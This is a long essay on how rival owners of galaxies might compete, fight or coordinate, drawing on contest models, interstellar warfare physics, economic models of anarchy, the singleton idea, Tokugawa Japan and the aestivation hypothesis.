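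How much they burn depends on how decisive a small lead is. We can add an exponent m to the contest function, so that A's share of the second galaxy is

xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ)

Each player then burns m/4 of a galaxy, as long as m is at most 2. When m is 0.1, doubling one's effort barely changes the result, and each player burns 5% of its holding. When m is 2, each burns everything and ends up with half a galaxy, the same amount it started with.

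Players burn more in total when there are more rivals. If ten players each owned a tenth of the first galaxy and m were 1, they would together burn 90% of it.

However, the size of the prize also matters. Suppose the two players own one galaxy between them and are racing for the other 20 billion. With m at 1, each would burn everything it had. They would lose one galaxy and share 20 billion, so the waste would be negligible. Now suppose they already own 99% of all galaxies and are competing for the last 1%. Each would burn 0.25% of all galaxies, which fits Shulman's expectation that the burning would decline towards the end.

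The waste becomes large if colonists have to win the reachable universe in many short steps. They can then use each newly claimed galaxy to compete in the next contest, and could repeatedly burn a large part of what they own.

### How much would the race burn?

Dai presented the game in an online discussion with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt thought, without much confidence, that rivals who never negotiated would burn only a small fraction of their resources, because that is enough to send an enormous number of probes at almost the maximum speed. Dai first objected that the energy needed rises without limit as a probe approaches the speed of light. Another participant replied that adding another nine to the percentage of light speed (99.9%, 99.99% and so on) eventually brings no meaningful advantage. Colonists would also need time to turn a galaxy into fuel, and by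 then the frontier would be far away.

Dai agreed that the argument from speed was inconclusive and argued instead that colonists could send more ships, including warships to protect them. There would always be tempting targets within range if no probe could usefully travel more than about ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies and colonists could quickly turn stars into energy, perhaps with small black holes.

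Toby Ord once thought Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlers would waste most of a galaxy's resources, but after looking into the question he lowered the probability to about 30%. He noticed that Hanson's papers, which never estimate the share lost, are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth. For instance, the racers might use up most of the starlight given off during the race but leave the stars themselves.

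Ord's 2021 paper helps explain why this could be so little. Stars will turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light over their lifetimes, so racers who lived on starlight would leave almost all the energy behind. Matter falling into a black hole gives up at least 5.7% of its mass as light, so racers with good enough black-hole technology could burn far more, and faster.

Like Armstrong and Sandberg, Ord expected settlers to need very few hops within a galaxy, probably too few for selection to favour Locusts. He was less sure about travel between galaxies. Overall, he thought nobody yet had a strong argument either way. A 30% chance of losing most of a galaxy is still a good reason for rivals to look for an agreement.

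### Bargaining with someone who wants nothing else

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such agreements. Suppose one side wants happy people and the other wants paper clips. Neither wants to burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, since each would rather turn it into what it values. In Dai's game, they could agree to split the second galaxy equally and burn nothing, leaving each with 1 instead of 0.75. They would need a way to hold each other to the agreement, but both would want it to work.

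Dai doubts that the two sides would get equally good terms, because a cautious or altruistic player cannot match a reckless one's threat to destroy everything. They may still reach an agreement without wasting anything, but the cautious player gets worse terms.

It may be impossible to reach an agreement with Locusts. Carlsmith imagines them arriving in a new galaxy and burning all of it to get to the next one 1% faster. They don't regard this as waste, so a deal in which both sides stop burning resources offers them nothing they want.

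In Dai's game, a Locust who cares only about winning as much as possible of the second galaxy burns its entire half of the first. With m at 1, the Eudaimonians' best reply is to burn about 0.21 of a galaxy.

| Eudaimonians' situation | They burn | They end up with |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement with a rival who wants to use resources | 0 | 1 |
| A race against the same rival | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| A race against a Locust | 0.21 | 0.59 |

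The Locust takes 71% of the second galaxy. The Eudaimonians could win half of it by burning everything too, but they would have only that half left to enjoy. They choose to give up part of the frontier because they value other things, and they still have more than half a galaxy to spend on those things. The Locust's advantage is therefore limited, at least if this is the last galaxy and the Locust cannot take what the Eudaimonians have kept.

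Carlsmith's answer is to stop Locusts from existing, or from growing strong enough to matter. This could mean forbidding people to create agents with such values, or limiting space colonization, reproduction and weapons. Carlsmith finds these powers frightening and compares using them to what the Greek god Cronus did when he ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. A civilization that restrained itself might also lose to alien Locusts that had not.

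We also do not know how bad a universe of Locusts would be. Carlsmith came to regret the name because it suggests mindless pests. To keep winning, Locusts would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and become ever more intelligent. If any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, their universe would contain a lot of consciousness. Carlsmith is less hopeful that Locusts would be kind, since they might cooperate with useful allies but would have no reason to be nice to the weak.

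Locusts would have no reason to stop expanding once every reachable galaxy had been claimed, but they could then expand only by taking galaxies from others. Carlsmith worries that they would put everything into weapons, forcing their neighbours to do the same. The Eudaimonians could then spend on what they value only the resources they did not need to keep the Locusts out.

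## War between galaxies and the cost of defending what one holds

The reserve the Eudaimonians need depends on how much harder it is to take a galaxy than to hold one. Suppose an attacker has to spend *k* times as much as the defender to win. If a rival of equal size attacks with everything it has, the Eudaimonians can hold out with a reserve of 1/*k* of their resources. If several such rivals attack together, they need a reserve of that size for each rival.

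| Value of k | Reserve against one equal rival | Against ten | Against fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | Cannot hold out | Cannot hold out |
| 10 | 10% | 100% | Cannot hold out |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

One rival with fifty times the owner's resources is as dangerous as a coalition of fifty rivals who each have as much as the owner. A conflict is *defence-dominant* if taking something requires far more resources than holding it, that is, if k is large.

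Most attackers want to gain something, so a smaller reserve than the table lists is enough to deter them. If k is 100 and the owner keeps 1% of its galaxy in reserve, attackers must spend a whole galaxy's worth of resources to win the other 99%. They end up with less than they started with, however many of them there are. The owner needs the 50% reserve only against fifty rivals who are willing to spend everything they have.

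Attackers could also stockpile energy. If a rival stored its whole output for 1,000 years and sent it all to arrive in a single year, the owner would need ten years' output to stop it. An owner that had set aside 1% of its output each year over the same period would have exactly that much, provided it could store the energy and guard the store.

Once cosmic expansion has cut off our Local Group from the rest of the universe, any one galaxy in the group could face a coalition of at most the other 54, most of which are tiny.

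### Lasers, projectiles and invasion fleets

Nobody knows what k would be in space, but physics gives some idea. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), Millidge imagines two civilizations that have nothing useful left to invent. One owns the Milky Way and the other Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Each can use the energy of every star in its galaxy.

A laser attack comes without warning, because nothing travels faster than light. Millidge supposes that an attacker could focus 10³⁵ watts on one target, enough to tear the Earth apart in a few thousandths of a second. Aiming is difficult because the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could still predict where stars and planets will be after that time, but not where a habitat with engines will be.

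If the habitat changed its speed by 100 metres a second at the start of those 5 million years, it would end up more than a light-year and a half from where the attacker expected it. To cover everywhere the habitat might be, the attacker would have to widen the beam until it was only about a tenth as strong as sunlight on Earth. A change of 1 metre a second would not save the habitat, because the beam would need less widening and would still be about 900 times as strong as sunlight.

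Focusing the beam is also harder than Millidge suggests. Light spreads out as it travels, and the smallest spot that a mirror can make has a radius of

r = 1.22 λL / D

where λ is the wavelength of the light, L is the distance and D is the width of the mirror. With a wavelength of one micrometre, hitting a spot 300 kilometres in radius from 2.5 million light-years away requires a mirror about 10¹¹ metres wide, or two thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Millidge suggests thousands of kilometres. An anonymous review, Space-Warfare-Analysis' *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, catches the mistake but overcorrects, giving a width at least a thousand times larger than the formula implies.

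A civilization that can enclose stars might build such a mirror out of many smaller ones. They would have to fill most of the disc, since gaps would send power elsewhere, and stay aligned to within a fraction of a wavelength. The defender has an advantage because it can fire at short range. From one light-hour away, a mirror less than five metres wide could make the same spot. But planets would still be in danger, because even if the attacker used mirrors only 1,000 kilometres wide and the beam spread over tens of millions of kilometres, the beam could tear the Earth apart in about half a day.

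Projectiles can steer to follow a moving habitat, but the light from their launch arrives first. At 0.9 of light speed, a defender who noticed the launch would have almost 280,000 years to prepare. At 0.99, the warning shrinks to 25,000 years, but each projectile needs nearly five times as much energy. Attackers would try to hide the launches among their other industrial activity and keep the projectiles cold and dark in flight. Defenders could surround their galaxy with sensors and with thin clouds of dust, which would damage the projectiles and make them glow.

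The defender only has to push a projectile off course, because space is so empty that the projectile will then probably hit nothing. Space-Warfare-Analysis objects that this takes a lot of energy. It estimates that pushing a million-tonne projectile 100 kilometres sideways would take about 10²⁰ joules if the defender has the 4,000 seconds that the projectile needs to cover its last light-hour. But the light that reveals the projectile takes 3,600 of those seconds to arrive, so the defender would have only about 400 seconds, and the push would take about 10²¹ joules.

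But a projectile of that size carries about 10²⁶ joules, a hundred thousand times as much. If only a thousandth of the laser's energy reached it, k would still be around 100. That counts only the energy of the shots. The defender also has to build lasers and sensors wherever projectiles might arrive, and would lose something whenever one got through.

Invasion ships are the least promising weapon because they have to slow down, and braking would make them visible to the defenders. A rocket would have to fire its exhaust towards the defenders for thousands of years. A ship could brake without fuel by dragging a magnetic sail through the thin gas between the stars, but the sail would glow. Any invaders who survived would have to build an industry in a galaxy where the defenders already owned everything useful. They might succeed late in a war, if bombardment had destroyed enough of the defenders'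 sensors for self-copying probes to hide in the wreckage and multiply.

Millidge concludes that a prepared defender could survive using a fairly small fraction of its resources, and that an attacker would usually use more resources than it could gain, so even an AI that wanted only paper clips would get more of them by not attacking. Rob Wiblin, who retold the argument for the organisation 80,000 Hours in 2026, expects each galaxy to remain with whoever reached it first. On this view, the owners would use few resources on war and could spend nearly all of them on what they value.

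### The hidden cost of being hard to hit

This safety depends on the defender having scattered before any attack, because lasers give no warning. Millidge recommends taking stars apart and dividing their hydrogen among billions of moving habitats, each with its own fusion reactor. Millidge accepts that these habitats would use energy less efficiently than a civilization built around fixed stars, but doesn't estimate by how much.

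An owner who gave up black holes because they were too easy to find, and relied on fusion instead, would lose most of its energy, far more than a reserve of 1%. Fusion turns about 0.7% of hydrogen's mass into energy, at most about an eighth of what the same matter could give off while falling into a black hole. The owner might instead keep its power stations around black holes and beam the energy to moving habitats, accepting that it could lose the stations in a war.

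Scattering might even produce more energy in the long run than leaving stars alone, because reactors could burn the hydrogen that stars never use. How much an owner gives up for safety therefore depends on what it would have built if it had felt safe.

Scattering also slows thought. A signal can cross a computer the size of the Earth in about a twenty-fifth of a second, but takes a year to travel between habitats a light-year apart. Owners who valued very large, fast minds would have to keep each one in a single place, where it would make a good target.

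### Where defence might fail

The defender's advantage depends largely on distance, so it is smaller between neighbouring stars than between galaxies. If an attacker fired a beam from ten light-years away, its information about the target would be only 20 years old when the beam arrived. A habitat that had changed its speed by 100 metres a second would be at most 63 million kilometres from where the attacker expected it. The Sun's whole output, spread over a disc of that radius, would be more than 20 times as strong as sunlight on Earth. Hanson's assumption that settlers at a single star could repel invaders with few resources is therefore less secure than the same assumption about a galaxy.

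Some weapons might make k irrelevant. Physicists don't know whether empty space is completely stable. If it isn't, someone might be able to trigger vacuum decay, a collapse that would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. No reserve would protect against that. Triggering the collapse would win nobody any territory, but a reckless owner could threaten to do it to extort resources.

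Vacuum decay could even give an impatient owner an advantage. If the owner triggered it in the middle of its own region, the outer parts would survive only for a while. The owner could still use them up quickly, but a patient rival would have less reason to fight for them. Attackers might also find ways to make stars explode or turn them into black holes, which would destroy the resources both sides wanted.

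Some attackers might not be seeking gain. Millidge mentions civilizations that hate their neighbours for ideological reasons and could besiege them indefinitely. If k is 100, an equal rival that spent a tenth of its income on bombardment forever would force the defender to spend only 0.1% of its own. But the habitats could never stop moving, so the defender might lose much more through reduced efficiency than it spent on weapons. A Locust could be just as persistent if it valued territory more than the resources it used to take it.

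Young civilizations are much easier to destroy. According to *MAD with Aliens?* (Korhonen 2013), a one-tonne object moving at 0.99 of light speed has the energy of 131 billion tonnes of TNT, about 20 times that of the world's nuclear weapons. Anyone with good telescopes could predict Earth's position millions of years ahead. Wiblin takes some comfort that nobody has destroyed Earth in the past billion years, which suggests that no hostile civilizations are nearby.

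Korhonen thinks that even a frightened civilization would hesitate to strike first. During the early Cold War, some American planners wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it became too strong, but they could not be sure of preventing retaliation. According to one assessment of nuclear forces, the ability to destroy ten cities after suffering a surprise attack was an adequate deterrent. An attacker in space would have similar doubts, because its target might have hidden colonies and other civilizations might be watching. Deterring attacks this way could take far fewer resources than stopping every projectile. It works best when the attacker has something to lose and expects some of its victims to survive.

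*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) is less reassuring. It considers travellers moving so close to light speed that time passes 10,000 times more slowly for them. On the way to Earth, they would see humans go from hunting and gathering to building spacecraft in less than a year. Rivals could appear so suddenly that the travellers would have a strong motive to hide or attack first.

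*Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (2022) argues that civilizations would have to defend themselves by colonizing every galaxy they could reach. If so, even an owner that didn't want more territory would have to keep expanding until no reachable galaxy was left to colonize.

### How much armed rivals spend on Earth

Economists have studied the same problem among countries. The economist Jack Hirshleifer used the word anarchy for any situation in which rivals can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, sets out a simple version of his model. Two countries divide their resources between guns and butter, and then share all the butter using a contest function like Wei Dai's, based on how many guns each has. The exponent *m* again measures how decisive a lead is. If the countries are equal, each puts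 this share of its resources into guns:

m / (1 + m)

That comes to 9% if m is 0.1, half if m is 1, and two thirds if m is 2. They may never fight, since both could do better by dividing the butter peacefully, but they still need the guns to get a good share. Here, unlike in the calculation with k, everything can be captured and defenders have no advantage.

The model also implies that being better at turning resources into things one values can leave a country with less than its rival. Suppose m is 1, the countries have equal resources, and the first can make four times as much butter as the second from the same resources. The first country gives up more butter for each gun, so it puts 42% of its resources into guns while the second puts in 83%. The second country gets two thirds of the butter, which is more than it could have made in a world without guns. The first gets about a fifth of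 what it could have had in such a world. Skaperdas compares this to the steppe peoples who repeatedly conquered richer farming states, though the result doesn't hold in every version of the model.

Such rivals don't always stay in balance. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, found that anarchy lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone has enough income to survive. If two rivals always arm in proportion to what they own and then fight over everything, the decisiveness of fighting, m, determines whether a lead grows or shrinks. When m is 2, a 10% lead grows to 21% after one round, and after five rounds the leader owns 21 times as much as its rival. When m is 0.5, the same lead shrinks to about 5% after one round and soon almost disappears.

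Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, found that, contrary to Hirshleifer's original result, anarchy between groups can be stable even when fighting is very decisive, if group members can leave the fighting to others. In a civilization of machines that all shared the same goals, members might not do this, in which case Hirshleifer's result would be the better guide.

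Real countries spend much less on weapons than most of these examples suggest. World military spending was $2.9 trillion in 2025, or 2.5% of world output, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026). Two equal rivals in the model would choose that share only if m were about 0.026. Either wars between countries are very indecisive, or most of what a modern country produces is hard to capture. A conqueror can take a wheat field more easily than the income of a software company.

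Early modern kings often spent most of their revenue on war, but that revenue was only part of the economy. In eighteenth-century Prussia, the army regularly took as much as three quarters of public spending, even in peacetime. If a state collected a tenth of national output and spent three quarters of that on its army, it would spend 7.5% of output on defence, the same share as Russia in 2025.

Countries cut military spending when a threat disappears. Conversable Economist's *Snapshots of Global Defense Spending* (2026) describes the fall in world military spending after the Soviet Union broke up. Germany spent no more than 2% of its output on defence in any year from 1991 to 2024, then 2.3% in 2025. Arab News' *Global military spending rises 2.9 percent despite US decline over Ukraine freeze* (2026) reports that world spending has risen for 11 years in a row and that its share of world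 output in 2025 was the highest since 2009. Because the world economy also grew, a 41% rise in spending over the past decade raised that share only from 2.2% to 2.5%.

A country fighting for survival can spend far more on defence than the world average. Ukraine spent 3.7% of its output on its military in 2016 and 40% in 2025. Some countries spent more than half of their output on the world wars, according to the economic historian Jari Eloranta. Russia spent about 2.3 times as much as Ukraine in 2025, excluding foreign aid to Ukraine, which SIPRI counts as spending by the donors. Ukraine has still lost territory. On Earth, then, defence can cost far more than a hundredth as much as attack, and most countries' low military spending probably owes more to deterrence, alliances and a lack of anything worth invading for than to cheap defence.

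Keeping a large reserve for defence can make war more likely. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) models states that are unsure whether their rivals want more territory. When a state arms to deter a rival, peace becomes less valuable to it, so it has more to gain from fighting, which gives the rival a reason to arm as well. An owner that needed half its galaxy for defence could double the resources it uses for what it values by eliminating its rivals, while one that needed only 1% would gain almost nothing.

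## A single world order with no rivals

Owners could also end their rivalry without destroying anyone, by submitting to a common authority. That authority would be a singleton if no one inside or outside its territory could threaten it. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) adds that it would control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens could reach it. But several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to ever affect each other. A singleton could be a democracy, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few basic rules and otherwise left people alone. It could also be a moral code. Suppose followers of a code favour one another and can spot cheats. Once there are enough followers, everyone else gains by joining,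 and the code could govern the world without a government.

### What competition might remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues that a singleton, a single world order with no rivals, may be the only way to save whatever makes life worth living. He imagines people who have copied their minds onto computers. To compete, they start buying abilities from specialists, first arithmetic, then language, and finally decisions about their own lives. Anyone who insists on doing their own thinking loses business to those who don't. The economy might end up very rich and clever, with nobody conscious left to enjoy it. In a milder version, people stay conscious but do only drab, repetitive work.

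Animals and humans have long spent effort on song, dance and decoration, partly to show others how fit or rich they are. Bostrom doubts that this will continue, though one might hope it does. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which minds that copy themselves don't need. Banks would already rather see a customer's account statements than their Rolex, and future auditors might inspect a mind directly. Some displays are also worthless in themselves, such as the feasts at which Kwakiutl chiefs destroyed large amounts of their own wealth.

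Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, and allows that minds roughly like ours might turn out to be the most efficient. He asks what we could do if they weren't. Careful copying could prevent random errors, but that wouldn't be enough, because minds also change as they learn and combine, and some people alive today would already gladly give up all leisure to get ahead. The remaining option is to change the incentives, for instance by taxing those who only work and subsidising those who also enjoy themselves, whom Bostrom compares to hobbyists.

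Suppose hobbyists own 90% of a country's wealth, and their wealth grows at 2% a year. People who only work own the other 10%, which grows at 3%. After 500 years the hobbyists' share would fall to about 6%. The government could prevent this by taking 0.9% of the workers' wealth each year and giving it to the hobbyists. Everyone's wealth would then grow at 2.1%, and the hobbyists would keep their 90%. But a neighbouring country that started equally rich and had only workers would be about 80 times richer after 500 years.

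Bostrom thinks that only a singleton could control evolution for long, because a local power that subsidised enjoyment would fall behind, and might abandon the policy early if it saw this coming. This conclusion is a little too strong, because falling behind is dangerous only if the richer neighbour can attack. If an attacker needed 1,000 times the defender's resources, the slower country would be safe with a reserve of 8%. But it would still lose most of the unclaimed territory, which Bostrom also counts as a disaster.

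### Why spending would cost no share

The treadmill argument is about shares of total wealth, and a singleton's share is always 100%. A singleton that spent 1% of its wealth every year for five centuries would still own all the wealth that existed.

A singleton that spent its resources would lose only what they could have grown into. A patient one might therefore save for a long time, as Ramsey's thrifty families did, but it could stop without losing out to a rival. It would also avoid the waste of competing. In Wei Dai's contest for a second galaxy, two rivals each burned half of what they owned, which a single owner of both galaxies would not need to do.

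None of this establishes what the savings would be used for. When Bostrom explained the idea on a mailing list in 1998, he said that a singleton implied global efficiency, but that the idea did not answer the question "efficient for what?"

### Reasons it might not spend

Competition could continue inside a singleton. Its ministries, companies and families would still want larger shares, and whichever grew fastest might gain enough influence to repeal the taxes that held it back. The workers in the example would need about 225 years to go from a tenth of the country's wealth to half, so a government would have plenty of time to notice, but it would have much less time with minds that could copy themselves in a day. Bostrom accepts that a stable singleton would have to regulate its own population, perhaps by banning the most dangerous kinds of agent.

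A singleton's goals might also drift. Bostrom suggests that people who plan to alter their own minds could first give a trusted friend, or a copy of themselves, the power to reverse the change. For distant colonies, he proposes giving every colonist a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on. The singleton could delay colonization until it could do this reliably.

A singleton would need an extremely reliable way to keep its colonies obedient. If a galaxy had 100 billion colonies and each had a one-in-a-million chance of losing the desire to obey, about 100,000 would lose it. Their neighbours would have to suppress them, which is hard if defence is as easy as Millidge thinks, but easy defence would also limit the harm the rebels could do to others. Even if the singleton's own goals drifted, most changes would affect what it spends its resources on, not whether it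 spends them, and without outside rivals nothing would favour a change towards endless growth.

A singleton can never be sure that it is one, because aliens might be on their way. That risk could justify a reserve, but not an unlimited one. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an attack that would take everything, and a reserve of 10% would defeat it. Holding the reserve would leave the singleton 90% to spend, which is less than the 99% it would keep on average without one. If a reserve of 0.5% were enough to defeat the attack, it would be worth holding, since it would leave 99.5%. A singleton that dreaded extinction might hold the full 10% anyway, and it would still have 90% of its resources for other things.

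Caution is harder to rule out as a reason for delay. A civilization about to fill galaxies with one way of life might want to be certain that it had chosen well. By Ord's figures, a million years of thought would lose only 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, so it would have little reason to hurry, and the same reasoning would apply after those million years. A perfectly patient agent might therefore never stop waiting, but this problem would arise even if there had never been any competition. A singleton also would not have to decide everything at once. It could live well in one galaxy, change its mind as often as it liked, and keep the other 20 billion in reserve until it was sure.

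### A ruler who has had enough

Suppose the singleton is one person who wants palaces, good company and a very long life. A single solar system might supply all of that, and the ruler would then have no use for the billions of galaxies they control.

What happens next depends on the ruler's other wants. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay co-written by the philosopher William MacAskill, points out that selfish wants usually weaken quickly as people satisfy them, while the wish to help others weakens more slowly. A ruler with enough resources could therefore end up spending nearly everything on others, even if their wish to do good is faint. Suppose each extra unit of comfort is worth less to the ruler than the one before, but each unit given away is always worth the same. If a ruler with 100 units chooses 99 units of comfort and gives away one, the same ruler with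 a million units would still take 99 units of comfort and would give away the other 999,901.

The evidence from today's rich is discouraging. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. A 5% return would bring them $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that return. They may not be rich enough yet to prefer giving to spending more on themselves, or their wish to give may weaken as fast as their other wants do.

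Some selfish wants may also never weaken. A ruler would spend all his resources if he valued 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000, wanted to keep collecting galaxies, or wanted ever more shrines to himself.

A ruler with modest wants would leave most galaxies idle. No rival would force the ruler to save them, but nobody would spend them either, so both sides of the argument would be wrong about those galaxies. The ruler could let other people use them without losing any comfort. The most likely reason to refuse is fear that anyone given a few million galaxies could become a rival.

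### The ruler's values and everyone else's

If a dictator covered the galaxies with shrines, the claim that growth ends in spending on what owners value would be true, even if nobody else liked the result.

Forethought's essay argues against the view, held by some people who read drafts of it, that even a world dictator would probably do well. They thought that with superintelligent advisers and unlimited time, the dictator would work out what was truly good and then want to bring it about. But according to the essay, people rarely ask for advice that might overturn their basic aims, and politicians choose advisers who already share their views. Even two people who agreed that only happiness mattered would still have to decide what happiness is and which kinds of mind produce the most of it. If there are no facts that settle these questions, there is little reason to expect them to agree.

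MacAskill now guesses that if humanity survives, the future will achieve on average only 5% to 10% of its potential value. In an earlier book, he put the figure at less than 1%. If people's ideas of a good future do differ that much, it matters a great deal how many people have a say in how the galaxies are used.

### Many powers bound by agreement

Agreements between separate powers would give more people a say. They could limit arms and expansion, so that each power could spend some of its resources without falling behind. Assadi treats such agreements as one of three ways to stop competition from deciding the future, along with world government and strong defence. If at least one of the three is needed, and each has a 50% chance of failing to appear even when the others are missing, competition has at least a 12.5% chance of deciding the future.

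People sometimes manage shared resources without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. They moved along by one spot each day so that everyone had a turn at the best ones, and they enforced these rules themselves.

Agreements between great powers are harder to keep. In Assadi's example, two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid fighting by dividing the disputed land 60 to 40, but the new land would make the stronger country even stronger, and it might then demand more. Each country could hand over a large deposit that it would lose if it broke the treaty, though somebody has to hold the deposits. They could also build machines together to enforce the treaty, but one side might secretly sabotage them. The winner of a 2015 programming contest wrote warhead-inspection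 software that looked legitimate but would accept objects containing very little nuclear material. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling nuclear weapons that it had kept.

If the powers could trust one another, they might gain enormously from trade. Suppose two groups each own half of every galaxy. One cares only about the Milky Way, and the other values all 20 billion reachable galaxies equally. If the second group trades its half of the Milky Way for the first group's half of everything else, both get almost all they want. Forethought warns that groups with more similar aims may gain less. For example, two religions that each want every galaxy for the worship of their own god have nothing to offer each other.

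Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Someone who does not care about animals could threaten to mistreat billions of them unless an animal lover pays. If such threats are sometimes carried out, they could destroy much of the value that trade creates. A singleton could forbid others from making threats, but it might make them itself.

A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked what would happen if several undying institutions with conflicting values fought forever, and whether natural selection would start again among them. An agreement among them would have to prevent that permanently. Bostrom imagines alliances whose members can alter their own motives so that they can never change sides, and notes that such an alliance would be a kind of singleton. Whether there is one power or many may therefore matter less than who belongs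 to the agreement and on what terms.

### Tyranny and stagnation

Rivals also do some good. A state that ruins its economy loses people and territory to better-run neighbours, and its citizens can see that others live differently. The Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* stresses that nobody could escape a bad world government by moving elsewhere.

A post on Econlib (2005) explains why rivals are especially dangerous to totalitarian states. Such a state survives only if its next leaders believe in it, but to keep up with freer countries it has to let them learn from abroad, and what they see there weakens their belief. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, adds that it could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind, and that stagnation might make it safer.

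A singleton, meaning a world government with no rivals, could either spend resources on concerts or ban them without losing any of its share to a competitor.

Death has so far limited how long any tyrant could rule, but it may not always. Forethought describes how a government could give an AI system the task of enforcing a constitution, store copies of the system in many places, and consult the original whenever later versions might have drifted. Leaders might also live forever, or design successors who shared their values exactly.

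Hanson also worries about the opposite problem. Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?* suggests that large systems of rules may decay with age, as many other systems do, and that global governance could spread the decay to the whole world at once. Overcoming Bias' later *Beware Competent World Govt* calls a capable government with bad values the most worrying possibility. Decay might at least bring competition back. Assadi notes that a world government that lasted a million years before breaking up would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time Earth can support life.

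Bostrom replies that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies, so that people could compare them and copy what worked. It would have to let some do better than others without letting any become strong enough to take over.

### Japan under the Tokugawa

No state has ever ruled the whole world, but after 1615 the Tokugawa family had something like that power within Japan. That year the family destroyed its last serious rival at Osaka Castle, ending more than a century of frequent civil war. The shogun, the military ruler, left some 260 lords in charge of their own lands but made it hard for them to fight. They had to pull down most of their castles, could not build new ones, and needed permission to repair the ones they kept.

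From 1635 the lords also had to spend alternate years in the shogun's capital, Edo, now Tokyo, and leave their wives and heirs there when they went home. The families served as hostages, much like the deposits that could secure a treaty. The lords had to keep up mansions in Edo and travel with large retinues, which often took half or more of their revenue.

This reversed the usual pressure of competition. Each lord could spend without falling behind the others because they had to spend too, and a lord who tried to save for an army would have attracted the shogun's attention. Trammell and Patel's minimum rate of spending for the rich would work in a similar way. The lords' spending supported theatres, printmakers, restaurants and craftsmen, and by the eighteenth century Edo had around a million inhabitants. Japan had almost no wars for more than 200 years.

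Japan's population grew fast in the seventeenth century and then almost stopped growing, so it did not simply absorb the benefits of peace. The shogunate counted about 26 million people in 1721 and 27 million in 1846, leaving out samurai and some other groups. Later marriage and infanticide held numbers down, but so did severe famines in the 1780s and 1830s, so a steady population does not prove that people were comfortable. Heavy taxes on peasants' rice funded much of the lords' spending.

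It is also unclear how much of the spending went on things the lords valued. They competed over the size of their processions, which the shogunate repeatedly tried to limit, and many went deep into debt. The mansions and journeys were partly a defence for the shogun, since they kept possible rebels poor and nearby.

Japan was not a singleton, because the lords kept their own soldiers and other countries could reach it by sea. The shogunate restricted contact with those countries. It forbade Japanese people to go abroad, expelled the Portuguese, and confined Dutch and Chinese traders to Nagasaki, though some lords continued to deal with Korea, the Ryukyu Islands and the Ainu people to the north. These restrictions kept foreign influence out but did not slow the growth of foreign power. In 1853 the United States sent warships to Edo Bay to demand that Japan open its ports, and the shogunate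 had no fleet that could stop them.

Within ten years the shogunate had relaxed the rules on attendance at Edo so that the lords could spend more on coastal defence. In 1868 an alliance led by the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū overthrew it, partly with weapons bought from the West. Both domains had been on the losing side when the Tokugawa won power in 1600, but had kept enough land and men to try again. The shogunate had suppressed its rivals for two and a half centuries without removing them. We cannot tell from this how long it would have lasted if no ships had come, or whether a government with nobody beyond its borders would have kept paying for the theatres.

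## Storing energy until the universe cools

An owner with no rivals to fear can choose when to spend its resources. If it mostly values things made of computation, such as simulated worlds full of happy people, it might get far more computation from the same energy by waiting for the universe to cool. This is because, by Landauer's bound, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to the temperature.

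### The case for sleeping

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggested that advanced aliens may already be storing energy until the universe cools. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through a hot summer. It would explain why we see no aliens, because they would have taken what they wanted long ago and would now be dormant.

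A computer has to put its waste heat somewhere. The coldest place available everywhere is the radiation left over from the Big Bang, which is now at 2.7 kelvin (K), or 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Its temperature halves whenever distances in the universe double. It cannot fall for ever, though, because in theory an accelerating universe also contains a very faint radiation whose temperature never changes. Sandberg and colleagues put this floor at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K. The gain from waiting is the ratio of the two temperatures:

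2.7 / (2.67 × 10⁻³⁰) ≈ 10³⁰

The universe's background temperature must halve about 100 times to reach its floor. It halves each time distances double, which Ord calculates happens every 12 billion years, so the cooling would take about 1.2 trillion years. Sandberg and colleagues give a figure of 1.4 trillion. Waiting longer than that gains nothing, so the owner knows when to start spending its stored energy. Without a floor, it might keep putting off spending forever, which Sandberg and colleagues call the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

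A gain of 10³⁰ would matter far more than winning extra galaxies. If the owner turned the Earth's mass into energy and used it once the universe had cooled, it could erase about 100 times as many bits as by burning the whole observable universe today. The owner could also switch itself off while it waited, so that it would not experience the delay.

### What to do before going to sleep

The owner would first have to collect its resources, since the expansion of space will cut typical clusters of galaxies off from one another in about 120 billion years. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that colonists travelling at almost the speed of light could send home about 2,700 times the mass of the owner's supercluster, a very large group of galaxies. Moving that mass would use up more than 92% of everything within reach.

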